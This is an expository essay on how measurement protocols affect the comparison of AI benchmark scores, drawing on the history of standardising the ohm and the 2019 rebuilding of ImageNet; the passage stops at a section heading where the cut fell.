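# Standard measurement procedures and the comparison of AI evaluation results

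## What a measurement procedure fixes and why its choices drop out of sight

People compare AI models by their scores on tests, usually called benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is most often the percentage that the model gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and researchers, customers and governments compare them to judge which model is more able and how fast the field is moving. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" reported two scores for one model on one test of interactive puzzles, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model and the test had the same names both times. Everything else that could make the scores differ belongs to the *measurement protocol*, the full set of choices that turns a model and a test into a score.

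### Defining a quantity and realising it

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the official vocabulary of the science of measurement, defines the *measurand* as the quantity that someone intends to measure (JCGM, 2012). This can differ from the quantity they actually measure. Suppose an engineer wants the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but measures it with a ruler in a room at 23 °C. Steel expands as it warms, so even an accurate reading is of the wrong quantity, and the engineer has to correct it.

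Defining a measurand is different from *realising* it, which means building an apparatus that approximately satisfies the definition. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, illustrates the difference with the second, the unit of time. A second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from an undisturbed caesium-133 atom, free from gravity, magnetic fields and heat. No laboratory can supply such an atom. More than a dozen atomic clocks around the world approximate the definition, but each deviates from it differently, so they tick at slightly different rates. Metrologists therefore treat none of them as exactly right. They model each clock to estimate how far it deviates from the definition, for instance by varying the density of the caesium atoms and calculating what the frequency would have been at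 zero density. They apply that estimate when they calibrate less accurate clocks, so clocks calibrated in different laboratories agree even though the laboratories' own uncorrected clocks do not.

An AI score relates to its measurand roughly as one clock's ticking relates to the second. The measurand might be skill at chemistry problems, which each laboratory's protocol realises a little differently. Physicists can correct a clock because they have a theory of what disturbs a caesium atom. Nobody has an equally good theory for language models, and quite often nobody has written down the definition of the measurand either. It could be what a model does with a bare question, or what it does after *elicitation*, when somebody has adjusted the prompts, tools and settings until the model shows what it is able to do. Two teams that choose different definitions can both measure well and still publish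 different numbers, because they are measuring different things.

JCGM's *Repeatability condition of measurement* describes conditions in which the procedure, operators, equipment, surroundings and place stay the same over a short time. *Repeatability* is how closely results agree under those conditions, as when a team runs the same evaluation twice in one afternoon. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when the place, operators and measuring system change. JCGM asks for a statement of what changed and what did not, as far as that is practical. An *interlaboratory comparison* is when several laboratories measure the same thing to find out whether, and by how much, their results disagree.

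The metrologists' sense of *comparability* is too weak for AI. According to JCGM's *Metrological comparability of measurement results*, two results are comparable when both trace back to the same reference. The distance to the Moon and the distance from Paris to London are comparable because both trace back to the metre. AI scores have no such shared reference. For them, the useful sense of comparability is that the difference between two scores reflects the models and not how they were measured.

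### The steps of one evaluation

A team that wants to know how good a model is at chemistry problems might let it use a calculator and web search.

The team first picks its *items*, the individual questions or tasks, and decides how many to use and which version of the set to take them from. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that people who use the same name for a benchmark do not always run the same version or implement it the same way. Cost pushes teams towards shorter sets. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a filter that keeps only tasks with a historical pass rate between 30% and 70%. The filter cuts the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and preserves the ranking of the models. However, the percentage scores can change, because the filter removes the tasks that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails.

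A measurement procedure also fixes the prompt, which can contain the question alone or add instructions, worked examples or an order to reason before answering. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a strict rule for when a change in wording leaves the measurement the same. The task or marking rubric, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode must all stay constant. By that rule, a paraphrased instruction is a variant of the same prompt, but an added order to reason step by step starts a new protocol.

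Then the team fixes the sampling settings. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a fragment other than the most likely one. The team also decides how many answers to collect for each item.

How a team accesses a model can affect evaluation results, even though it seems like a routine technical detail. The team can call the developer's service, go through a reseller, or run the model on its own machines if the developer has released it. Epoch AI identifies bugs and instabilities at the companies that serve the models as the biggest source of evaluation errors, with newer models affected most. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a news report on the same analysis, says the provider is one of two choices that Epoch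 marks as high-impact.

The other is the *scaffold*, which gives the model tools, memory and a loop of steps so that it can act as an agent that searches, reads, calculates and tries again. The scaffold is part of the *harness*, the software that gives the model the test items, collects its answers and scores them. For the chemistry test, the team must choose the search tool, what the model may keep from earlier steps, and when the loop ends.

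That last choice also involves the budget, since a run uses text, time and money, and somebody has to set the limit. The Hugging Face article cites a study of six agents on 300 business tasks in which the settings tuned for accuracy alone cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as cheaper ones that did about as well. The budget also includes computer memory. Engineers at Anthropic studied this in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents working at a computer's command line. Each task runs in a sealed-off environment with a memory allowance. If the guaranteed allowance equals the hard ceiling, a momentary spike in memory use kills a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The public leaderboard used a more lenient host. Few leaderboard readers would think to ask about this, but Anthropic ran the test under six resource settings to measure how much it matters.

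Once the model has produced several paragraphs, the harness must find the answer in them, a step called answer extraction. A parser that looks for the word "Answer" followed by a letter will miss a correct letter if the closing sentence gives it in a different format. The team has to decide whether to count that as a wrong answer, and how to score refusals and runs that hit the limit.

Graders can compare the extracted answer with a key, or a human or another language model can judge it. If a language model judges it, the score also reflects that model's habits. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that seven language models gave to the same texts. It attributed 33.4% of the variance to systematic differences between the models' providers and 32.2% to residual disagreement, which leaves about a third for the texts themselves. A chemistry answer with one correct number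 gives graders less room to disagree than that, but a chemistry explanation may give them at least as much.

Aggregation turns the marks into one figure. The team can give equal weight to each item or to each branch of chemistry. If the model answered each item five times, the team can report the average or the best of the five, which is always at least as high.

Even with two options at each of these nine steps, 512 protocols could share one test name. Most of the differences may have little effect on scores. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Epoch AI found that most developers' own scores were close to those from its standardised runs.

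### What a shared protocol cancels and what it leaves

A simple model helps to sort out which differences do harm. Write the score as a sum of four parts:

score = model effect + protocol effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is the part of a score that comes from the model, whichever protocol the team uses. The protocol effect raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. The interaction is what a specific model gains or loses under a specific protocol beyond those two effects. The noise is the variation when the same team repeats the evaluation with the same model and protocol.

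The following numbers are invented. Model A has a model effect of 62 points and model B has one of 58. Protocol 1 lowers every model's score by 5 points and protocol 2 raises it by 5. The second half of the table also includes an interaction of 3 points, which favours A under protocol 1 and B under protocol 2. Noise is zero throughout.

| Invented scores | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, no interaction | 57 | 67 |
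| Model B, no interaction | 53 | 63 |
| Model A, with interaction | 60 | 64 |
| Model B, with interaction | 50 | 66 |

Without interaction A leads by 4 points under either protocol, because subtraction removes the 5 points that both models gained or lost. Trouble comes only from mixing protocols: A's 57 against B's 63 makes the weaker model look 6 points better. With interaction the shared protocol no longer rescues the comparison. A leads by 10 under protocol 1 and trails by 2 under protocol 2, although both models sat the same test in the same way each time. In general,

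A − B = difference in model effects + difference in interactions + difference in noise

and the ranking flips when the interaction favours B by more than the model effects favour A. Here that is 6 points against 4. The "true" lead of 4 is less solid than it looks, too. It is an average over these two protocols, and a third could shift it.

Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) report something close to the harmless case in *Metrology for AI*. They studied WordSim-353, an older test in which people had rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words from 0 to 10 and computer systems tried to match the ratings. When they collected the ratings again with the original guidelines, the new averages correlated at 0.87 with the old ones. They scored four published systems against the original and two re-collected versions, and the order of the systems stayed the same. But the scores changed so much that the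 worst system's score on the original version was higher than the best system's score on one of the new versions.

Evidence on interactions in current language models is mixed. Epoch AI reports that scaffolds make more difference to weaker models, which is by definition an interaction, though it may only narrow the gap between models and not reverse it. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the type of prompt had a significant effect for every pairing of model and dataset it examined. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, its test statistic was 97 for Google's Gemma and 333 for Meta's Llama. This suggests that the models differ in sensitivity, but the statistic grows with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, and a prompt effect shared by all the models could produce a significant result in every pairing. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) tried three families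 of prompt and claims that the variance due to prompts, including their interactions with the model, is small compared with other sources. Both findings can be right, because the size of an interaction depends on the particular models, tasks and protocols. It can be measured only by running more than one protocol.

Noise is easier to deal with. For a test of *n* items with *k* answers to each, *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the variance of the score as

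(μ − μ² − σ²) / (nk) + σ² / n

where μ is the model's average chance of a correct answer and σ is the spread of that chance from item to item. The first term comes from luck within an item, the second from the luck of which items are in the test. With invented values of 200 items, μ = 0.60 and σ² = 0.14, one answer per item gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and ten answers bring it down only to 2.7. Beyond that the team needs more items. A single run per item has another drawback, which *Brittlebench* (2026) admits for its own design: chance variation between runs gets mixed into the apparent effect of the prompt, so its estimate of that effect is an upper bound.

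Repeating a measurement does not reduce the error from choices the procedure holds fixed, such as temperature or scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* points out that this error shrinks only if the evaluator averages over several designs. Ten thousand more questions under one protocol would make the score very precise, but it would still contain the same interaction.

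### How the choices become invisible

Readers see little of the protocol, even though so much depends on it. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour called this *black-boxing*, "the way scientific and technical work is made invisible by its own success". Once a machine runs well, its users attend to its inputs and outputs, and the better it runs, the less they need to know about the inside. The historian Joseph O'Connell traced how standards circulate between laboratories, but someone using an ohmmeter need not think about those standards.

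WordSim-353 shows how a scoring method can become standard without anyone prescribing it. Its creators didn't specify how to score a computer system, and most researchers settled on comparing the system's ranking of the word pairs with the ranking by average human rating. The averages hid how much the raters disagreed. Because the creators had published every individual rating, Welty and colleagues could compare the four systems with each rater separately. They found no significant difference between any two systems (p-values from 0.19 to 0.72). On this analysis, the test was not sensitive enough to detect the differences that researchers had been interpreting as progress.

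Today software fixes many of the choices in a measurement procedure. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, calls the harness a "measurement contract" that fixes prompt templates, answer parsers, metrics and aggregation rules, among other things. Few people knowingly agree to these choices. A researcher installs the harness, enters the names of a model and a test, and gets a number. The template and parser came with the download, and whoever wrote them may have had a much older model in mind. In open software anyone can read the defaults, but researchers have no reason to do so until two scores disagree.

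Defaults also change. *Drift* is an unannounced change in how people carry out a procedure whose name stays the same. A provider may change how it serves a model, or a new release of a harness may accept more answer formats, and scores from before and after the change go into the same column. Results can also change because the world has changed, even when the procedure has not. The pair "Arafat" and "peace" averaged 6.73 out of 10 in the original WordSim ratings and 1.19 in the later collection, which used the same guidelines.

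*Redefinition* is an announced change to the procedure, the items or the scale, usually with a new version number. Metrologists have redefined their own central term, the measurand. The previous edition of their vocabulary defined it as the quantity "subject to measurement", which for the steel rod would be its length in the warm room. The 2012 text defines it as the quantity *intended* to be measured, and a note records the change. Redefinition visibly breaks a series of scores, and evaluators can then repair the series by *linking*, which means using items or models common to both versions to place old and new scores on one scale. With drift, they have no date from which to start linking. Welty and colleagues hold that any change in the procedure, even in the guidelines for raters, creates a new instrument. Taken literally, that would leave very few pairs of AI scores from the same instrument,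 but it rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that two scores do come from the same one.

### The call for a metrology of models, and an objection

Several researchers have concluded that AI needs its own measurement specialists. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) compare the field to early microscopy, when the people who studied small things also ground their own lenses, and call for a separate discipline of "model metrology". In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) wants a formal theory that would state what kind of scale each AI measurement has and which comparisons that scale permits.

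The obvious objection is that an ability is not much like a length, and Perrier himself lists the differences. Two rods laid end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths, but no similar operation joins two abilities. Models change with further training, their performance depends on context, and evaluators must infer an ability from answers instead of reading it off an instrument. Saxon and colleagues go further and call general capability a poorly defined target. They propose measuring narrower things, such as whether an airline's chatbot follows the airline's refund policy, with new test cases generated for each customer's needs. This makes the measurand much clearer but loses a good deal of comparability, since customers with different test cases have no score in common.

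The objection is a reason not to model AI scores on the metre, but metrology also has scales that only rank. JCGM classes the Rockwell C hardness of metals and the octane number of petrol as *ordinal* quantities, which means that a procedure puts the samples in order but differences and ratios between the values have no meaning. Engineers use both scales every day, and both depend entirely on everyone following the same procedure. If AI scores are of this kind, a fixed protocol matters more than it does for length, and a correction from one protocol to another is harder to justify. The sum of four effects is also harder to justify, because it treats a gain from 50% to 55% as equal to a gain from 90% to 95%. Some interactions would shrink or vanish if the scale were stretched differently. A reversed ranking would remain, because no stretching that keeps the scores in order can put model A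 back ahead of model B under protocol 2.

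## The ohm: how laboratories agreed on a unit and then revised it

Electrical resistance, the degree to which a wire opposes a current, can be added like length, unlike ability. Even so, it had no common unit before the 1860s. According to *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units* (Silsbee, 1949), early experimenters each used as their standard a piece of wire of a specified material, length and thickness. A resistance in one experimenter's units was of little use to anyone without the same wire.

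The telegraph industry needed better electrical standards. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, liked to tell how in 1858 he had persuaded the makers of the first transatlantic cable to measure its copper and insulation more carefully (Gooday, *Moralizing Measurement*). Hunt (2020) writes in *Units and Standards* that without agreed standards, precise electrical results were of little use outside the place where they were obtained. In 1861 Thomson called on the British Association for the Advancement of Science to set up a committee. James Clerk Maxwell and the engineer Fleeming Jenkin led it, determined the value of a unit by experiment in 1862–64, and sent standard coils around the world. Cable makers then aimed to produce a cable that was in effect a string of these coils, with its properties recorded at each point.

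### British coils and German mercury

The German engineer Werner von Siemens had introduced a rival unit in 1860. It was the resistance, at 0 °C, of a column of pure mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section. Mercury is easy to purify, and Silsbee adds that it resists current much more than any other pure metal at room temperature and that its resistance changes less as it warms. A laboratory could follow the recipe itself instead of waiting for a coil from London. But the unit's size had no connection with the rest of physics.

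The British committee cared most about that connection. A current *I* through a resistance *R* produces heat at the rate *I*²*R*. In the committee's "absolute" system, one ampere through one ohm produces exactly one joule per second. Anyone using Siemens's units would have to include a conversion factor in every such calculation. Mitchell, in *Absolute Measurement and the Second Quantification of Physics*, describes eliminating such coefficients as one aim of absolute measurement. Physicists also wanted to trace every unit back to mass, length and time, and to link those to unchanging features of nature.

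The drawback was that the absolute ohm was defined without reference to any physical object, so the committee had to work out by experiment how many absolute units a particular coil contained. Mitchell writes that telegraph engineers struggled to tell a unit from a material standard, and were incredulous when physicists told them that a resistance could be expressed as a velocity. In this system, an absolute ohm is a billion centimetres per second, or a quarter of the Earth's circumference per second. Grant and Thompson note in *Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867* that the committee considered mercury alongside the wire standards. Thomson backed making the standards from a stable metal alloy, but Gooday says that Thomson's support was not enough to defeat Siemens's case for mercury.

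The coils also turned out to be wrong. *On the specific resistance of mercury* (1883) summarised new experiments that put the British Association unit at 0.9865 of the absolute ohm it was supposed to equal, an error of 1.35%. Engineers who used British coils could still compare their cables, because their measurements shared the same error. But a physicist who treated these units as absolute ohms when calculating the heat produced by a current would get a figure about 1.4% too high.

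### What the congresses settled

The Paris congress of 1881 kept the absolute definition of the ohm, as the British wanted. It also decided to represent the unit with a mercury column, as Siemens wanted, according to *Technikatörténeti szemle* (1978), a Hungarian journal of the history of technology. The column would have a cross-section of one square millimetre, but its length was still to be determined.

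An international commission settled on a length of 106 cm and called the resulting unit the "legal ohm", though no government ever made it law. In January 1892 the Leipzig professor G. Wiedemann wrote to the head of Germany's national laboratory to confirm a length of 106.3 cm, and a congress in Chicago recognised that length the following year.

The Chicago congress also created a new problem by recommending a separate physical standard for each of three units: the mercury column for the ohm, a rate of silver deposition for the ampere, and a chemical cell for the volt. It treated these as equivalent to the absolute units, and the US Congress wrote both sets into law in 1894. But a volt is by definition what drives one ampere through one ohm. Fixing all three separately makes Ohm's law something to test by experiment, with a numerical coefficient that will probably not be exactly 1. Better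 measurements soon showed that the physical standards also differed from the absolute units.

A conference in London in 1908 separated the two systems, keeping the absolute units as fundamental and defining "international" units close enough to them for practical use and legislation. It specified the ohm and the ampere independently and derived the volt from them. The argument over whether the second independent unit should be the ampere or the volt had "waxed violent", according to Silsbee. Lord Rayleigh, who presided, put the mercury definition to the vote, though he admitted he thought it might be a "fifth wheel to the coach".

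### How laboratories kept their ohms in agreement

In 1910 delegates from the British, French and German national laboratories took their standard resistors to Washington and compared them with the American ones. The German ohm was 10 parts per million (ppm), or 0.001%, larger than the British. The committee adopted the mean of the two, which was 7 ppm smaller than the American unit. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), thought the difference too small to matter in ordinary work and did not change its certificates. For the next 37 years it used one ohm on certificates and a slightly smaller one in international comparisons.

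The ohm was still officially defined by a column of mercury, but each national laboratory maintained it with a group of wire coils. The Americans compared ten coils with one another about every six months, replaced any that had drifted from the others, and assumed that the average had not changed. This method could not detect all ten drifting together. Silsbee admits that the American unit's apparent steadiness from 1909 to 1932 owed a good deal to luck, since some coils rose in resistance while others fell. The British and German laboratories used only four coils each, and theirs tended to rise. Both laboratories discovered this when they went back to mercury columns, and they cut their units by 30 and 33 ppm.

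To compare two countries' units, the home laboratory measured a coil and sent it abroad. The host laboratory measured it in its own unit, preferably monitored it for some months, and sent it back to be measured again. As an invented example, suppose the home laboratory measures 1.000010 ohms before the trip and 1.000014 after it. Assuming steady drift, it takes 1.000012 as the value halfway through. If the host laboratory measured 1.000020 at that point, its ohm is 8 ppm smaller than the home laboratory's. The drift during these trips was also a warning about reliability. It ranged from less than 1 ppm to 80 ppm, for coils that had passed through many laboratories and ended up half a world away.

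Comparisons could also mislead. The British ohm was 3.3 ppm smaller than the American one in 1939 and appeared to be 19.3 ppm smaller in 1946. Splitting the change evenly between the two units implied that the American unit had grown by 8 ppm. A separate calculation, from reference coils at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris, gave 7.5 ppm, but the two figures agreed by coincidence. The British checked their coils against others of high quality, found several discrepancies, and raised the provisional value of their unit by 18.2 ppm. The calculation from the Paris coils had relied on an assumption about the years 1936 to 1939 that was probably false.

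A laboratory that discovers a standard has been drifting for years can drop it and carry on from the most recent comparison, but the error that gradually accumulated then stays hidden in the unit. Alternatively, it can go back to before the drift began, recalculate without the bad standard, and accept a sudden jump in the unit. Metrologists called this second method "recapturing the unit". The Americans used it for the volt, which jumped by 4.6 millionths of a volt on 19 September 1933, but used the first method for the ohm.

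### The work behind a universal unit

The historian Joseph O'Connell argued in a 1993 article, "Metrology: The Creation of Universality by the Circulation of Particulars", that an ohm is the same everywhere because particular objects, and people who know how to handle them, have travelled between the places that use it. The American record fits this view well. The first US standard resistors came from a firm in Berlin, and the German national laboratory assigned their values, so the early American ohm was the German one. Later, American scientists crossing the Atlantic for other reasons often carried resistors and standard cells from one national laboratory to another.

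Ordinary users also depended on shipping resistors between laboratories. A laboratory in San Francisco could send a resistor to Washington for recalibration at a tiny fraction of the cost of setting up its own mercury column. This gave its instruments *traceability*, an unbroken chain of calibrations back to the national standard. The great advantage of Siemens's unit was that an isolated laboratory could make it for itself, and this mattered less as laboratories became better connected.

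The historian of science Simon Schaffer is more interested in labour and authority. In *Late Victorian Metrology and its Instrumentation*, subtitled "A Manufactory of Ohms", Schaffer (1991) treats the physics laboratory as a workplace that had to produce standards, where every coil depended on disciplined work and a trusted institution. In his later *Ceremonies of Measurement*, he argues that measures always depend on mediation between instruments, tools and practices, and that getting them to move or work together is not easy. Mitchell's account of the absolute units supports this, because physicists needed new teaching tools and decades of persistence to persuade other professions.

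Later users no longer saw much of this effort, an example of what Latour described as black-boxing. In the mid-1880s electrical engineers began to use meters with dials marked in volts or amperes. Gooday explains that these meters replaced both the manual work of an experiment and the skill of interpreting it. The dispute over mercury also faded. The commemorative text on IEEE Milestones Wiki's *Standardisation of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867* lists Siemens as a contributor, alongside Thomson, Maxwell and Jenkin.

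### Three planned changes and their sizes

By the late 1920s physicists and engineers were using electrical methods to measure heat, pressure, acidity and much else, and the difference between international and absolute units had become a nuisance. In 1929 the international advisory committee on electricity resolved to return to the absolute system, to put measurement on a basis "free from arbitrary characteristics". The Germans had wanted to define the units in absolute terms but keep them at their existing sizes, to spare everyone the transition. In 1933 G. A. Campbell suggested defining the ohm by a single physical resistor, but if that resistor drifted, the magnetic permeability of empty space, a constant of nature, would appear to drift with it.

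The change took almost twenty years, partly because absolute measurements are slow and partly because of the Second World War. From 1 January 1948, one mean international ohm counted as 1.00049 absolute ohms. The factor for American certificates was 1.000495, because the American unit was slightly larger than the mean.

The change of 1990 had a different cause, the quantum Hall effect, which was discovered in 1980. In certain semiconductor devices at low temperature and in a strong magnetic field, resistance takes fixed values that depend only on constants of nature. This gave laboratories a standard that does not age. *Special Report on Electrical Standards* (Taylor, 1987) describes the September 1986 session at which the advisory committee planned the worldwide changeover. Every laboratory was to use the same *conventional* value, 25,812.807 ohms, for the resistance on which the effect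 is based. This made the laboratories consistent with one another even if the value was not exactly right. The US ohm grew by 1.69 ppm, its first adjustment since 1948 according to *The Ampere and Electrical Standards* (Elmquist, Cage and colleagues, 2001).

Before the change, American metrologists published instructions for the new units. Kupferman's *Changes in the Volt, Ohm and temperature and long range impact* advised the contractor laboratories that took their standards from the Primary Standards Laboratory on how to respond.

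On 20 May 2019 a revision of the international system of units fixed the exact values of the Planck constant and the charge of the electron. The quantum Hall resistance is calculated from these two constants, and BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the ampere* (2019) gives it as 25,812.8074593045 ohms. This is 17.793 parts in a billion larger than the 1990 value. The British national laboratory told customers in NPL's *SI Info to companies calibration services for electrical quantities* (2019) that the change could matter for some standard resistors, but it expected most people not to notice.

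| Change | Size of the step | Number for an unchanged resistor |
|---|---|---|
| British Association unit to absolute ohm | 13,500 ppm | falls |
| International to absolute ohm, 1948 | 490 ppm (495 on US certificates) | rises |
| US ohm to conventional quantum Hall value, 1990 | 1.69 ppm | falls |
| Conventional to exact value, 2019 | 0.0178 ppm | rises |

### Converting a reading from 1947

Suppose an American certificate from 1947 gives a resistor's value as 100.0000 international ohms. Converting that value to today's ohms takes three steps. It is easy to adjust the number in the wrong direction at each step, because a larger unit gives a smaller number.

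| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of 1947 | none | 100.000000 |
| Change of 1948 | multiply by 1.000495 | 100.049500 |
| Change of 1990 | divide by 1.00000169 | 100.049331 |
| Change of 2019 | multiply by 1.000000017793 | 100.049333 |

Rasmussen's *Ny volt, ny ohm, ny temperaturskala*, a Danish article on the 1990 change, confirms the direction of the middle step. After the change, the stated value of a resistor with an older US calibration was about 1.7 parts per million too large.

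Six decimal places are too many for this result, however. The factor of 1.69 ppm is right for a reading taken just before the 1990 change, but applying it to a reading from 1947 assumes that the American coils held steady for four decades. Elmquist and colleagues report that an absolute measurement in 1949 put the American unit 6 ppm below the true ohm, and that another in 1961 put it 0.6 ppm above, with an uncertainty of 2.1 ppm. On a resistor of 100 ohms, 6 ppm is 0.0006 ohms, so the sensible answer is about 100.049 ohms. The 2019 step is far smaller than 6 ppm and could be left out. The result is the resistance the coil had in 1947, and if the wire has aged since then, no conversion can give its present resistance.

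The conversion works because laboratories measured the same coils in both the old unit and the new one, published the ratio, and changed over on a fixed date. Precise American electrical certificates issued in 1947 also gave the values in the new units, and those issued in 1948 also gave them in the old, which made conversion easier still. A reader needs to know which country issued a certificate, because the mean factor and the American one differ by 5 ppm. The reader also needs the certificate's date to tell whether to apply the 1948 factor, which is by far the largest of the three.

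### Does negotiation make a standard arbitrary?

Committees chose the ohm, argued over it and changed it four times, and they could have given the unit any size. The British committee picked a multiple of a billion because it was convenient for engineers, but a different multiple would have served physics equally well. Metrologists acknowledge that the size was a choice when they call the 1990 value conventional.

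Once people have defined the unit, they have to measure a coil's resistance and cannot settle it by agreement. Later experimenters found that the British Association committee had made an error of 1.35%. By the 1940s British and American laboratories had four ways to measure resistance in absolute units. One balanced the voltage across a resistor against the voltage from discs spinning in a magnetic field, and others used coils whose electrical properties the experimenters could calculate from their dimensions. These methods depended on different apparatus, so their results could have disagreed.

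Experimenters who share training, theory and measuring rods might all make the same mistake. To guard against this, two groups of American physicists working on the ohm used different kinds of length standard. The timing of the decision is easier to question. When the advisory committee recommended going ahead in 1939, the German, Japanese and Russian laboratories had not finished their measurements. The committee relied on good agreement between the British and American results, and also cited the growing inconvenience of delay. Deciding that the evidence was good enough was a negotiation, and the 1949 measurement showed that the American unit was still a few parts per million out.

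So the historians are right about how a standard spreads, but a standard need not be arbitrary to spread that way. Any laboratory with the right equipment can now use the quantum standard to produce an ohm without anyone else's coil, which is roughly what Siemens wanted from mercury. BIPM still checks whether laboratories agree, and this still involves travel, so it has built a complete quantum Hall system that its staff can take to the laboratory they are checking. In a comparison with Spain's national laboratory, both sides measured a 100-ohm resistor against their own quantum standards, using the same agreed value to fifteen digits (BIPM, 2025).

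## ImageNet: rebuilding a test from its published description

AI researchers seldom have to build a test from a written description, as laboratories did with Siemens's mercury column, because they can download an exact copy. But in 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, rebuilt ImageNet, an influential test of image recognition, from its published description to learn how good that description was. Models scored about 12 percentage points lower on the new version, on average, but ranked in nearly the same order.

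### What dataset builders have to agree on

A published description leaves out much of what its authors had to decide. *Agreements 'in the wild'* (Engdahl, 2024) describes a group of company and university researchers making a video dataset of everyday activities, filmed from the point of view of the person doing them. The group wanted the activities to be "in the wild", which in computer vision means natural and unscripted.

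To decide what counted as an everyday activity, they used a standard list based on an American government survey. The list did not always fit the lives of the people filming, who lived in quite different circumstances. The researchers therefore negotiated with them until the recordings suited the project. They also wrote guidelines so that annotators would describe the videos consistently. Engdahl calls these efforts *alignment work*, meaning the informal persuading and supporting that makes a written standard function in practice. (The term has nothing to do with aligning AI systems with human values.)

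In this case, the creators mostly aligned the participants with the project. The finished dataset contains videos and labels but no record of who persuaded whom to film what. Another group with the same list and guidelines might have reached different agreements and ended up with different videos. Engdahl studied one group and did not measure how much the agreements affect a model's score, but the study casts doubt on the claim that the activities are unscripted.

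Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that people construct every *ground truth*, the set of answers that researchers treat as correct, by deciding what to observe, which categories to use and who assigns them. In one of their examples, a team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. The team then merged the types into 5, trained a new model and got 92%. Neither set of answers is wrong, and people choosing a landing site for a rover would have to say which distinctions they need.

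Sometimes nobody can recover the decision. The creators of a popular mushroom dataset classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, and users can no longer tell which ones they were. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter, reports that researchers lost the exact procedure used to turn an older government collection into MNIST, a famous test of handwritten digits. Others later had to reconstruct it by matching images from the two collections.

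Calling a ground truth "constructed" means that people could have chosen otherwise, not that the scores would have been much different if they had. Almost any sensible procedure would label a clear photograph of a goldfish as a goldfish. Högberg and colleagues want researchers to test how much the choices matter by building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results, and they cite the Berkeley experiment as a model.

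### ImageNet's recipe

ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. They searched Flickr and other websites for pictures matching each noun, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to decide whether each picture matched its noun. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part.

"ImageNet" usually means the 2012 edition of an annual competition, which used 1,000 of the categories. According to *Datasets*, 118 of them are dog breeds, and the reasons for the exact choice are not entirely clear. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues described how they had created the test. By then, more than fifty institutions had entered the competition.

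Scoring also involves a choice between *top-1* accuracy, which counts only a model's first guess, and *top-5* accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among five guesses. Top-5 accuracy helps when a picture shows several things, but not always. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of a picture of a dog sitting in a street. A model could guess two kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, all plausible, and still be marked wrong. The paper cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label.

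### The experiment and its result

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet pictures for almost ten years, so the models might have become good at those particular pictures and not at recognising objects in general. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new set of pictures by repeating the original process as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

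They gathered candidates from Flickr, using only pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals, since cars and phones had changed since then. They showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 pictures with instructions based on the original ones, and at least ten workers judged each picture. Every grid also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could measure how often workers selected those and choose new pictures with similar selection rates. After removing mislabeled pictures by hand, they had ten pictures for each category, 10,000 in all.

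They then tested models spanning a decade of research. The results for five of them, with top-1 accuracy in per cent, were:

| Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Under top-5 scoring the best model fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. Yet the fall was so regular that a straight line predicts the new top-1 score from the old:

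new score = 1.11 × original score − 20.2

A model that scores 80% on the original test set would score about 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scores 60% would score 46.4%. The gap between them would grow from 20 points to 22.2.

Recht and colleagues' leading explanation for the fall was that the new pictures were slightly harder. Chance cannot explain it, because with 10,000 pictures the margin of error is only about one point either way. Years of tuning on the original pictures would have been a more worrying cause, but then the later models, which came after the most tuning, should have lost the most, and the better models tended to lose a little less. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a loss from tuning that was the same for every model.

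They also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a test with much smaller pictures, and the models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. People did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, which suggests that the new pictures were harder only for the models.

### The share of workers who had to pick a picture

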